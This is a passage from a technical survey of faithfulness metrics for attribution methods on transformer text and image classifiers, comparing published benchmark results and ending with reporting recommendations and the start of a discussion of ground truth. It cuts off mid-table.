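AUAC, the area under the activation curve, measures the probability the model assigns to its original answer across the partial texts, so higher is better. AU-MSE is the area under the squared difference between the model's outputs for the partial and full texts, so lower is better. AU-MSE can reflect changes that barely affect AUAC. If the raw score for "positive" falls from 9 to 5 while the score for "negative" stays at 0, the probability of "positive" remains above 0.99, but the squared difference is 16.

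Ali and colleagues' relevance rules beat plain Gradient×Input on SST-2, as measured by AUAC. Bakish and colleagues later fine-tuned three LLaMA models on IMDb and used both scores to compare AttnLRP with PA-LRP, which adds relevance for word positions.

| Model | Method | Generation AUAC | Generation AU-MSE | Pruning AUAC | Pruning AU-MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.63 | 0.777 | 6.55 |
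| LLaMA-2 7B | Position relevance only | 0.771 | 6.79 | 0.771 | 6.82 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | PA-LRP | 0.796 | 6.52 | 0.790 | 6.33 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, quantised | AttnLRP | 0.774 | 11.35 | 0.767 | 10.07 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, quantised | PA-LRP | 0.785 | 10.14 | 0.778 | 9.69 |
| Tiny-LLaMA | AttnLRP | 0.803 | 8.07 | 0.792 | 4.03 |
| Tiny-LLaMA | Position relevance only | 0.788 | 3.92 | 0.788 | 3.95 |
| Tiny-LLaMA | PA-LRP | 0.806 | 4.92 | 0.805 | 4.08 |

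(Quantised models store their weights with fewer digits to save memory.)

PA-LRP has the best AUAC on every model, but its lead over AttnLRP is never more than 0.017. It also improves AU-MSE in five of six comparisons, the exception being pruning on Tiny-LLaMA, where AttnLRP is slightly ahead. Bakish and colleagues claim a 51.41% improvement in the generation test on Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure matches the version that uses only position relevance. For PA-LRP itself, the reduction from 8.07 to 4.92 is 39%.

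The version of PA-LRP that uses only position relevance comes close to AttnLRP, although it ignores the relevance of the words' content. PA-LRP's results also depend on how it combines layers. When it no longer collected positive relevance separately in each layer, its generation AUAC on LLaMA-2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Some of PA-LRP's advantage may therefore come from adding up positive values across layers, which a method without position relevance could also do.

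Like insertion and negative perturbation for images, generation and pruning can produce the same partial texts in opposite orders. Their AUAC values are almost identical in most rows.

### Contrast-CAT on four datasets

Han and colleagues tested Contrast-CAT, which compares a text's activations with those of texts from another class. They removed between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored, and reported the area under the AOPC curve. For BERT-Base, they used 2,000 random test reviews from each of three datasets and all of the SST-2 test sentences. Each cell below gives the highest-first result (higher is better), followed by the lowest-first result (lower is better).

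| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.424 / 0.133 | 0.412 / 0.093 | 0.386 / 0.249 | 0.335 / 0.158 |
| Rollout | 0.327 / 0.166 | 0.282 / 0.130 | 0.329 / 0.373 | 0.339 / 0.126 |
| Attention × its gradient | 0.054 / 0.707 | 0.045 / 0.660 | 0.109 / 0.681 | 0.075 / 0.709 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.461 / 0.089 | 0.473 / 0.063 | 0.432 / 0.215 | 0.458 / 0.061 |
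| AttCAT | 0.527 / 0.078 | 0.470 / 0.063 | 0.461 / 0.205 | 0.644 / 0.119 |
| TIS | 0.560 / 0.104 | 0.494 / 0.082 | 0.463 / 0.252 | 0.618 / 0.135 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 / 0.058 | 0.687 / 0.048 | 0.654 / 0.147 | 0.738 / 0.047 |

(TIS masks groups of tokens and measures the effect on the output.)

Contrast-CAT leads on all four datasets, whether the highest-scored or the lowest-scored tokens are removed first. The order can change how the other methods rank. On IMDb, AttCAT beats Transformer Attribution by a wide margin when the highest-scored tokens are removed first, but loses to it in the reverse order.

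Much of Contrast-CAT's lead comes from a step that tests its candidate maps by removing words and keeps the best maps. Averaged over the four datasets, its AOPC is 0.696 with this step and 0.556 without it. The average for TIS is 0.534, so the lead shrinks from 0.162 to 0.022 without the step. Because TIS had no such step, the comparison gives little evidence that contrasting activations is much better than TIS's approach. Selecting maps this way is still legitimate if the user wants the most effective map and accepts the extra computation. Contrast-CAT took 2.1 seconds per SST-2 sentence, while TIS took 22.7.

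The row for attention multiplied by its gradient is odd because its results are far worse than raw attention's, and removing its lowest-scored tokens badly damages the prediction. A reversed sign in the baseline's code could produce this pattern. Reversing the ranking would swap the two numbers in each cell, giving averages of 0.689 when the highest-scored tokens are removed first and 0.071 when the lowest-scored are removed first. Contrast-CAT, the best method, averages 0.696 and 0.075. With its ranking reversed, a simple method that uses one forward pass, one backward pass and no selection would roughly match Contrast-CAT.

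Han and colleagues also report log-odds, and Contrast-CAT leads on that metric too. The reported values are all positive, although the paper's formula gives negative numbers whenever the probability falls. For BERT with the highest-scored tokens removed first, the sum of AOPC and log-odds is between 0.80 and 0.91 for every method and dataset, so the log-odds column provides little independent evidence.

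The results on other models are less uniform. The researchers compared Contrast-CAT with up to five methods on DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. When the highest-scored tokens are removed first, Contrast-CAT has the best AOPC on all four models. On Llama-2, it scores 0.620 on IMDb and AttCAT scores 0.368. When the lowest-scored tokens are removed first, lower scores are better, and the two methods are much closer, at 0.146 and 0.150. On Amazon, raw attention beats Contrast-CAT, with 0.217 against 0.233.

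On GPT-2, AttCAT's ranking works on Amazon reviews (0.541 and 0.129) but is almost exactly backwards on IMDb (0.043 and 0.679). Raw attention and rollout have identical scores on every Llama-2 dataset, which is unexpected for two different formulas. These results make the baselines on the larger models less convincing than those on BERT.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation on short reviews

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests its method, LTP, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model that answers by generating text. To explain an answer such as "positive", LTP starts with the direction in the model's final state that raises that word's score. It propagates this direction to the input in one backward pass. An input token's attribution score is the inner product of its embedding and the direction that arrives at its position.

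At each attention head, LTP sends half the signal through the values, a quarter through the queries and a quarter through the keys. In the feed-forward network, it splits the signal equally between the two branches that the model multiplies together. These proportions match AttnLRP's equal splits, and LTP also takes its softmax approximation from AttnLRP. With these default settings, the two methods should give very similar maps.

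The IMDb test used 1,000 short reviews of 200 to 500 characters, half positive and half negative. Jantsch and colleagues replaced the embeddings of removed tokens with zeros and left the model's instructions intact. Disruption is the area under the probability curve as the top-scored tokens are removed, so lower is better. Recovery is the corresponding area when only the top-scored tokens remain, so higher is better. The total is recovery minus disruption.

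| Method | Disruption | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 84.44 | 85.93 | 1.49 |
| Input×Gradient | 82.65 | 84.34 | 1.69 |
| Rollout | 85.33 | 92.47 | 7.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 81.29 | 92.41 | 11.12 |
| Last-layer attention | 79.68 | 91.57 | 11.89 |
| LTP | 69.34 | 99.51 | 30.17 |

LTP's total is about two and a half times that of the next best method. The researchers suggest that it does well because the evidence in a review is spread over many words, and LTP follows both the content that attention moves and the calculations that direct attention. Their question-answering results fit this explanation, because a single phrase usually contains the answer in that task, and averaged attention weights do almost as well as LTP (72.40 against 74.78).

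LTP also does far better than plain Input×Gradient, which is barely better than random. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that transformers need corrected gradients. But the comparison includes no relevance-propagation method, so it doesn't show whether LTP improves on AttnLRP, the method most similar to it. The reviews are also much shorter than most IMDb reviews, and LTP's advantage may differ on longer ones.

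### Deleting, masking or replacing a word

A word can be removed in several ways, and each can give a different result. In "The acting is not superb", deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing it with BERT's mask token leaves a gap that BERT learned to fill during training, so the model may infer a negation from the context. Replacing it with "truly" adds new evidence for the positive label. Setting its embedding to zero keeps the other words in their positions but gives the model a vector that corresponds to no word.

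Researchers have used most of these options. Abnar and Zuidema replaced words with an "unknown" token, Atanasova and colleagues masked them, and Jantsch and colleagues used zeros. As with images, every replacement makes the text somewhat unlike the training data. A language model can suggest plausible substitutes, but these may also carry sentiment.

Changing a word also changes how the model attends to the remaining words. To examine this effect, Huang and Chan ran their tests in two ways. With dynamic routing, the model calculates new attention weights for the altered text. With fixed routing, it reuses the weights from the original text, so only the missing content affects the output. Grad-ELLM, the attribution method they propose, had the best comprehensiveness score on IMDb with dynamic routing, but was third with fixed routing, behind raw attention and Value Zeroing, which blanks out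 one token's representation at a time and measures the effect. Both versions are reasonable, since dynamic routing measures what the model does without the word and fixed routing measures how much the word's content contributed to the original calculation.

### Removing words partially

Zhao and Aletras proposed a softer test that uses the size of each score as well as its rank. It blanks out a random part of each token's vector instead of deleting whole words, and the token's score determines how much is blanked out. The altered input should stay closer to what the model normally processes.

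Huang and Chan describe a version for language models in which a token with score s keeps its vector with probability s and otherwise has it set to zero. They measure the resulting change in the model's probabilities for the next word with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions without overlap. Let Δ₀ be the change when every vector is zero, Δ_keep the change when high-scored tokens tend to stay, and Δ_drop the change when high-scored tokens tend to disappear. Then

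$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Soft-NS measures sufficiency and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both. If Δ₀ is 0.8, Δ_keep is 0.2 and Δ_drop is 0.6, both scores are 0.75.

These metrics have a flaw, because a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text. Suppose one method scores three words 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and another scores them 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 1.8 words on average and the second keeps 1.16. The first will probably get a better Soft-NS simply because the model receives more text.

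Huang and Chan correct this by raising all the scores to a power α, chosen separately for each map so that the average score equals a target π:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

With a target of 0.6, the first method's scores don't change. The second method's scores need an α of 0.5, which turns them into 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The two methods then get the same result, as they should if only their overall scale differed. The researchers repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

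### How the ranking changes

The correction nearly reverses the sufficiency ranking on IMDb. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had to answer with the single word "Positive" or "Negative". Higher is better in every column except the number of words kept.

| Method | Words kept before correction | Soft-NS, original | Soft-NS, corrected | Soft-NC, corrected | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
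| Raw attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 | 0.433 | 0.257 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 | 0.420 | 0.262 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 | 0.437 | 0.215 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 | 0.410 | 0.169 |
| Input×Gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 | 0.402 | 0.193 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 | 0.399 | 0.168 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 | 0.412 | 0.177 |

Random scores ranked second before the correction because they kept 80 words on average. After the correction they ranked last, and raw attention rose from second-to-last place to first. The original Soft-NS therefore mostly measured how much text each method kept.

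The corrected comprehensiveness results are less reassuring, because random scores still beat all three gradient methods in the table. Only raw attention, Value Zeroing and Grad-ELLM do better than random. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B on SST-2, random scores also beat Saliency, Input×Gradient and Value Zeroing. Huang and Chan found that methods generally beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5. They leave open whether the model needs more context to do the task or whether the methods rank the top words wrongly.

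Grad-ELLM resembles BiCAM but discards negative scores. It multiplies each token's value vector by the gradient at the output of the attention block and weights the result by the similarity between query and key. It rescales these similarities to between 0 and 1 instead of using the softmax, which would concentrate most of the weight on a few tokens. The resulting heat map is dense, and many words receive similar scores.

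Deletion and insertion tests use only the ranking of words by score, and Huang and Chan argue that this puts dense maps at a disadvantage. If three words have scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, noise of 0.02 can change their order. The same noise cannot change the order of scores of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10. A deletion test treats both rankings as equally certain, so a small error in a dense map can make it remove the wrong word first.

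Their results support this only in part. On Llama, Grad-ELLM's deletion score for IMDb is 0.252 with the ordinary softmax weights and 0.215 with the softened ones, so denser maps do worse. On Mistral-7B, the softened weights do slightly better (0.230 against 0.227). Grad-ELLM may also order the most important words less accurately. Deletion removes 5% of the tokens at each step for every method, so the amount of retained text cannot explain Grad-ELLM's lower deletion score.

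Grad-ELLM's good results on the corrected scores should also be read with some caution. The researchers tried combining 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers and chose the best number for each dataset and model using the same scores they report. Grad-ELLM's lead in average comprehensiveness on Llama also depends on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Raw attention and Value Zeroing have higher averages over the other four datasets.

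### Comparing AOPC between models

AOPC also depends on how easily a model's prediction changes. Suppose one classifier relies almost entirely on "superb" to identify positive reviews, while another relies on many redundant words. Removing a few words will lower the first classifier's probability far more, even if the heat maps for both are perfect. Contrast-CAT's IMDb scores of 0.738 on BERT and 0.620 on Llama-2 therefore don't show that it explains BERT more faithfully.

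Edin and colleagues proposed normalised AOPC to deal with this problem. It compares a heat map's AOPC with the lowest and highest values that any removal order could achieve for the same model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Suppose a heat map has an AOPC of 0.517 on a model where the possible values run from 0.15 to 0.55. Its normalised score is 0.92. On a second model, where the values run from 0.05 to 0.32, a heat map with an AOPC of 0.30 has a normalised score of 0.93. The two heat maps are about equally good for their models, although their original scores differ by more than 0.2.

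For a single text, the correction cannot change which of two methods ranks higher, because it rescales both scores in the same way. It can change their order in the average over many texts, because texts with a narrow range of possible scores gain weight.

Finding the exact limits requires considering every removal order, and a ten-word text has more than 3.6 million. For longer texts, the tester can use beam search, which builds the order word by word and keeps only the most promising partial orders. Beam search gives approximate limits and adds many model runs. Even with normalisation, the model is still tested on texts with missing words, so a method can score well by finding words whose absence confuses the model.

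## Do the rankings survive a change of model, metric or code?

Most of the comparisons so far used one or two models and a few related tests, often run with the researchers' own code. Someone choosing a method for a different model needs to know whether the ranking still holds. In an August 2026 preprint, Nishankar and colleagues examined this by running 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers under the same conditions.

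### Thirteen methods on eight classifiers

The eight classifiers are ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and seven vision transformers with different kinds of attention. They all classified photographs from a fixed set of 1,000 in ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object masks. The researchers explained each model's predicted class, rescaled all heat maps to the range 0 to 1, and scored them with Quantus, an open-source library of tests for attribution methods.

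To measure how well the maps locate the object, they first used the pointing game. The tester finds the single highest score in the heat map and checks whether it lies inside a box drawn tightly around the object. The result is the share of photographs with a hit:

$$\text{PG}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on ResNet-50, 0.93 on ViT-B/16 and a perfect 1.00 on Swin, MaxViT and MobileViT. On EfficientViT, which uses linear attention, it scored 0.70 on the smaller model and 0.55 on the larger one. A randomly chosen point scores 0.61, so Grad-CAM did worse than chance on the larger model.

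EfficientViT does give Grad-CAM a final grid of features, but Nishankar and colleagues found that the strength of these features varies less across the grid than on Swin. Over 20 photographs, the spread was 0.29 of the mean, compared with 0.56 on Swin. They suggest that linear attention spreads information over the whole grid, so that Grad-CAM's peak no longer marks the object. This is plausible, but 20 photographs and two sizes of one model are not enough to establish the cause.

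They ranked the methods on each classifier by pointing game score and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of classifiers. The average was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT was only 0.17.

Much of this disagreement comes from two closely related methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM++ gives each location its own weight instead of averaging the gradients over the image, and its score fell from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16. Without these two methods, the average correlation is about 0.60 when recalculated from the published scores, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT rises from 0.17 to 0.87. The remaining nine methods, which use gradients or masking, keep much of their order when the model changes, at least in the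 pointing game.

The benchmark can't show whether the rankings of transformer-specific methods transfer to other models. It tested Rollout and AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16 and didn't include Transformer Attribution. The classifiers also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so a difference between two of them could come from their size or their type of attention.

The researchers also took the absolute value of every score before testing, which limits the comparison. If a method correctly gives a human face a score of −3 as evidence against "sheep", the test treats it as 3. This can hurt signed methods such as Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP, but it doesn't affect Grad-CAM because its scores are never negative.

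### From boxes to exact masks

The pointing game is lenient because a box usually contains much more than the object. Suppose a snake fills only the four patches on the diagonal of a 4 by 4 grid. The smallest box around it covers all 16 patches, so every heat map scores a hit. In the benchmark, the boxes cover 59% of the photograph on average, which explains why random points do so well.

The energy-based pointing game uses the whole heat map and the exact mask. It divides the total score on the object by the total score in the photograph:

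$$\text{EBPG}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{object}}s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

If a heat map gives one background patch a score of 1 and each of the four snake patches 0.25, half of the total score lies on the snake, so the EBPG is 0.5. The ordinary pointing game would still count a hit, although the peak lies on the background. A random map's expected EBPG is the share of the photograph that the object covers, which averages 0.18 in the benchmark.

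The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, which adds noise to the photograph several times and scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies.

| Classifier | Grad-CAM, PG | Grad-CAM, EBPG | VarGrad, PG | VarGrad, EBPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
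| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Random baseline | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM's three perfect scores in the pointing game drop to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55 on EBPG, because roughly half of the heat lies off the object even though the peak always falls inside the box. These values are still about three times the random baseline. On MobileViT, Grad-CAM beats VarGrad by 0.10 in the pointing game but ties with it on EBPG. Grad-CAM fails on the larger EfficientViT by both measures.

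A weakness of EBPG is that it depends on the relative sizes of the scores as well as their ranking. Suppose a map gives the four object patches a score of 1 and the twelve background patches 0.25. Its EBPG is 4/7, or 0.57. Squaring every score keeps the ranking the same but raises the EBPG to 0.84. VarGrad's scores are variances, which are averages of squared differences, so some of its success may come from this effect. SmoothGrad also uses gradients of noisy copies but averages them without squaring, and its EBPG on ResNet-50 is only 0.46.

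The pointing game results also contradict the 2021 comparison, in which rollout matched the object masks far better than Grad-CAM on ViT-Base. On the same architecture, Nishankar and colleagues report pointing game scores of 0.93 for Grad-CAM and 0.64 for rollout. The two comparisons use different photographs and measures, and they apply Grad-CAM at different points in the network. The published results are not enough to tell which difference reversed the order. EBPG could have helped, but the researchers did not calculate it for rollout or AttnLRP.

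### A stable map can be uninformative

Max-sensitivity tests whether a heat map stays the same when the photograph hardly changes. The tester makes slightly altered copies, computes a heat map for each, and records the largest difference from the original map:

$$\text{MS}=\max_k\,\lVert s(x+\delta_k)-s(x)\rVert$$

Here δ_k is the small change in copy k, and a lower value means a more stable map. Nishankar and colleagues used three copies per photograph.

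Rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a max-sensitivity of 0.09 (lower is more stable), compared with 0.19 for RISE, 0.93 for AttnLRP and 3.29 for Input×Gradient. But its pointing game score of 0.64 is barely above the random baseline of 0.61. Its maps are nearly flat, so they have little room to change. Low max-sensitivity doesn't show that a method's maps are informative, since a method that returned the same map for every photograph would score a perfect 0.

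The ranking also depends on whether the tester takes the median or the mean over photographs. In a rerun on 100 photographs, Grad-CAM++ had a median max-sensitivity of 2.0 on ViT-B/16 but a mean of 18.1, because some photographs had far higher values, up to 523. The researchers trace this to a division in the method's formula, whose denominator can approach zero when all tokens attend to one another. On the smaller EfficientViT, Grad-CAM++ is more stable than Grad-CAM by the median (0.71 against 0.89) but far less stable by the mean (276 against 1.49), with one photograph contributing most of the 276.

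### Why faithfulness correlation barely separated the methods

Faithfulness correlation tests whether the scores predict the effect of hiding pixels. The tester hides a random set of pixels, adds up their scores, and records the drop in the model's output. After repeating this with many random sets I_1, I_2 and so on, the tester calculates

$$\text{FC}=\text{corr}_m\Big(\sum_{i\in I_m}s_i,\;F_c(x)-F_c(x_{\setminus I_m})\Big)$$

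If sets with higher total scores cause larger drops, the correlation is close to 1. In the benchmark, the average correlations for all methods and classifiers lay between −0.072 and 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues found no evidence that any methods consistently ranked above others across the eight classifiers (p = 0.57).

The settings explain much of this. Each set contained 224 of the photograph's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent. On ViT-B/16, that is about one pixel per patch, so the model's output should barely change. The total score also hardly changes from one random set to the next, especially for a smooth heat map. Taking absolute values adds to the problem for signed methods. If two hidden pixels have scores of 3 and −3, their effects should cancel, but the test gives them a total of 6.

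Each photograph also provided only 20 pairs of numbers. If the pairs were unrelated, the correlations would have a standard deviation of 1/√19, or about 0.23. The observed standard deviation across photographs was between 0.22 and 0.25, close to what chance alone would produce.

Averaging over 1,000 photographs should reduce this noise to about 0.007, so an average of 0.085 would normally indicate a real effect. But some averages may come from fewer photographs. All 33 pointing game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT and the smaller EfficientViT are multiples of 0.02, a pattern that 50 photographs would produce but that would be very unlikely with 1,000. With 50 photographs, the noise in an average correlation would be about 0.033, which fits the published range. Grad-CAM's fall on EfficientViT is too large to be noise from a sample of that size, but many smaller differences could be.

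The faithfulness estimate, a related measure, removes 448 pixels at a time and correlates their attribution scores with the change in output. It separated the methods somewhat better, but Grad-CAM's value changed from 0.229 on ResNet-50 to −0.093 on MaxViT. After correction for testing five metrics, the differences between methods were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Nishankar and colleagues consider this result inconclusive because a test on eight classifiers has little statistical power.

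### Ten faithfulness metrics on the same maps

The two measures could disagree because of the benchmark's small settings. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison in *DeepFaith*. They trained a network to produce heat maps and compared it with existing methods on ten faithfulness metrics, across 12 combinations of data and model.

The table shows where five of the 15 methods ranked when they explained DeiT's predictions on retinal scans. Monotonicity correlation is like the faithfulness estimate, but it uses a rank correlation and compares the scores with how much the output varies rather than how far it falls. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression to masked copies of the input.

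| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate | Monotonicity correlation | Deletion | Negative perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| LRP | 14 | 15 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Occlusion | 8 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Kernel SHAP | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepFaith | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

LRP ranks first on monotonicity correlation and last on the faithfulness estimate, even though both metrics correlate scores with the model's response to missing input. Among all 15 methods, Kernel SHAP ranks first on deletion but not in any of the other four columns. If a paper reported only one column, its results could support recommending Integrated Gradients, LRP, occlusion or Kernel SHAP, depending on the column.

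Rankings also change with the metric on text. On a transformer that classified IMDb reviews, Kernel SHAP had the best insertion score of nine methods (0.819) and the worst deletion score (0.655, where lower is better). Occlusion tied for second place on deletion (0.210) and for last place on insertion (0.760). The insertion scores hardly differ, though, so the reversal is smaller than it looks from the ranks. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, much as Blücher and colleagues combine the two removal orders, gives 0.55 for occlusion and 0.16 for Kernel SHAP.

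Guo and colleagues average each method's ranks across the ten metrics, and DeepFaith has the best or joint-best average on every task. On the retinal scans its average rank is 3.4, ahead of Kernel SHAP at 4.2. But one removal test counts about three times in the average. For every method in that comparison, the deletion score and another metric, region perturbation, add up to almost exactly 1, and a third metric is nearly identical to region perturbation.

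DeepFaith also had an advantage in training. Guo and colleagues used all ten metrics to select the heat maps it learned from, then trained it to raise a correlation between scores and output changes. Its competitors had no such step. LIME and Kernel SHAP used only ten masked copies of each photograph, far too few to estimate separate values for 196 patches.

The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect the metrics to agree. It proves that an explanation whose scores correctly order the effects of every possible removal would be best on all ten metrics. For some models, however, no such scores exist. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird whenever at least one wing and at least one leg are visible. Removing both wings changes its answer, but removing the left wing and the left leg does not, so the right wing must have a higher score than the left leg. Removing both legs also changes the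 answer, but removing the right wing and the right leg does not, so the left leg must have a higher score than the right wing, which is a contradiction. With such a model, the metrics may favour different explanations even if every method works perfectly.

What replaces removed pixels can change the ranking of models as well as methods. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four kinds of classifier to find defects in maps of semiconductor wafers. When they replaced removed pixels with zeros, a small vision transformer explained by rollout had a deletion score of 0.211 (lower is better), while Swin and two convolutional networks, explained by Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the removed pixels instead, the order of the model families reversed. Zeros are a sensible choice for these maps because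 zero already represents the empty background, but they would turn part of a photograph black.

In the wafer study, a model's apparent explainability also depended strongly on the attribution method. With RISE, all four classifiers had deletion scores of about 0.1, better than with rollout or Grad-CAM. Most of the original gap between the models therefore came from pairing them with different methods.

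### Reproducing a published ranking

Rankings may change with the code even when the model, photographs and metric stay the same. Hu and colleagues (2024) wanted to make heat maps resistant to attacks (tiny changes to a photograph designed to mislead a model). Their method, denoised diffusion smoothing (DDS), adds random noise to the photograph, removes it with a diffusion model, and then computes the heat map. They reported that DDS improved Transformer Attribution on attacked photographs, and also published scores for five methods without DDS.

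Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to reproduce these results. They first compared heat maps for unattacked photographs with the ImageNet-Segmentation masks. On ViT-Base, the mIoU for raw attention was identical to the 2021 value, and the mIoU for Transformer Attribution differed by only 0.04 points.

The scores for rollout and LRP depended on which implementation was used. With Chefer and colleagues' code, both came close to the 2021 results. Switching to the code in Hu and colleagues' demonstration notebook raised mIoU from 55.4% to 59.9% for rollout and from 32.7% to 40.7% for LRP. Transformer Attribution's lead over rollout shrank from 6.6 points to 2.1, and LRP no longer looked like noise.

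Kurek and colleagues trace both gaps to a small difference in how the two programs pass relevance through linear layers. This explanation makes sense for LRP but is puzzling for rollout, whose formula uses only attention weights. Either the notebook's "rollout" does more than the formula, or another difference contributed. In both cases, a reader cannot tell from the method's name alone what the program computed.

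The researchers then attacked the photographs, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range. The table shows the mIoU on ViT-Base.

| Method | Hu and colleagues | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Rollout | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Transformer Attribution with DDS | 0.65 | 0.58 |

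DDS still helps Transformer Attribution, so the main claim holds here, but the ranking of the other methods changes. Among the five methods without DDS, LRP falls from second place to last place, while rollout rises from fourth to a tie for first. Grad-CAM's published score of 0.58 is well above the 0.41 that Chefer and colleagues measured without any attack.

In the published scores, each method from raw attention to Transformer Attribution is exactly 0.02 above the one before it, and DDS scores 0.03 above Transformer Attribution. The same steps recur for three models and three sets of photographs, with two exceptions. Independent measurements would rarely be so regular, and neither the 2021 results nor the reproduction shows a similar pattern.

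Kurek and colleagues could not explain the difference. Hu and colleagues told them that the public code was out of date, but did not send the newer version. Kurek and colleagues therefore had to guess some settings, such as how many noisy copies to combine, which may account for part of the difference. The reproduction's results also depend on the model. On ViT-Base, DDS raised the mIoU of both rollout and Transformer Attribution from 0.52 to 0.58. On DeiT, it raised Transformer Attribution from 0.46 to 0.60 but lowered rollout from 0.48 to 0.47, which moved Transformer Attribution from below rollout to above it.

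Code affected the 2026 benchmark too. Nishankar and colleagues report a mean max-sensitivity for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 of 1.94 with a public library but 0.27 with their own short program, which they ran on 100 photographs. They attribute the gap to the software and the choice of layer. Grad-CAM ranks ninth of 13 methods for stability with the first value and would rank third with the second.

### What a paper has to report

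A ranking can be checked only if another team can rebuild the whole calculation. Jia and colleagues come close to what this requires. They state that they trained each classifier from three random starting points, tested 198 wafer maps per run, removed pixels in 20 steps, and gave RISE 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. A comparison of attribution methods on transformers should report at least the following:

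- the file of trained weights, the size of the input and how the program prepares it, including the cut-off for long texts
- the code version of each attribution method, the layer it reads and its settings, such as the baseline or the number of masked copies
- the class that each heat map explains, and whether the accuracy or probability in the results refers to that class
- every change to the scores before the test, including absolute values, rescaling, enlargement to pixels and the threshold for a mask
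- for removal tests, the order, the amount removed at each step, the filling and the number of repetitions
- the images or texts behind each number, the random seeds and the way of averaging
- the score that random maps obtain under the same procedure

Papers should report the scores for individual inputs alongside the averages. These scores would show how many photographs a mean includes and whether a few of them dominate it. They would also expose copying errors. In Guo and colleagues' appendix, for example, the detailed results for DeiT on ImageNet repeat those for EfficientNet on retinal scans and contradict the paper's summary. Readers can see that something is wrong, but they cannot work out the correct ranking without the individual scores.

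## Why is there no single correct explanation to test against?

A tester can check a classifier's answer against a photograph's true label, but has no such reference for a heat map, because a trained network does not come with a list of the inputs it used. The network's weights describe its computation completely, but Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) point out in *FunnyBirds* that this description is too complex for anyone to comprehend, so an explanation has to simplify it. A heat map for ViT-Base reduces the computation to 196 numbers, and several reasonable ways of doing this give different numbers.

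### One function, several defensible answers

Suppose a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "not" and "bad", as in "not bad at all". Let x be 1 if the review contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and define y the same way for "bad". The classifier computes f = x AND y, which is 1 for "not bad at all" and 0 for any review that is missing one or both words.

Removing either "not" or "bad" lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each word a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. Shapley values average each word's contribution over both orders in which the words can be added. The first word adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each word gets 1/2. Occlusion correctly shows that the output depends entirely on each word, and Shapley values correctly divide an output of 1 between two words that play the same role. No experiment on the classifier could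 show which score is the true contribution.

The scores also depend on the baseline. The table gives Shapley values for the same review and classifier with three different baselines.

| What replaces a missing word | Score for "not" | Score for "bad" |
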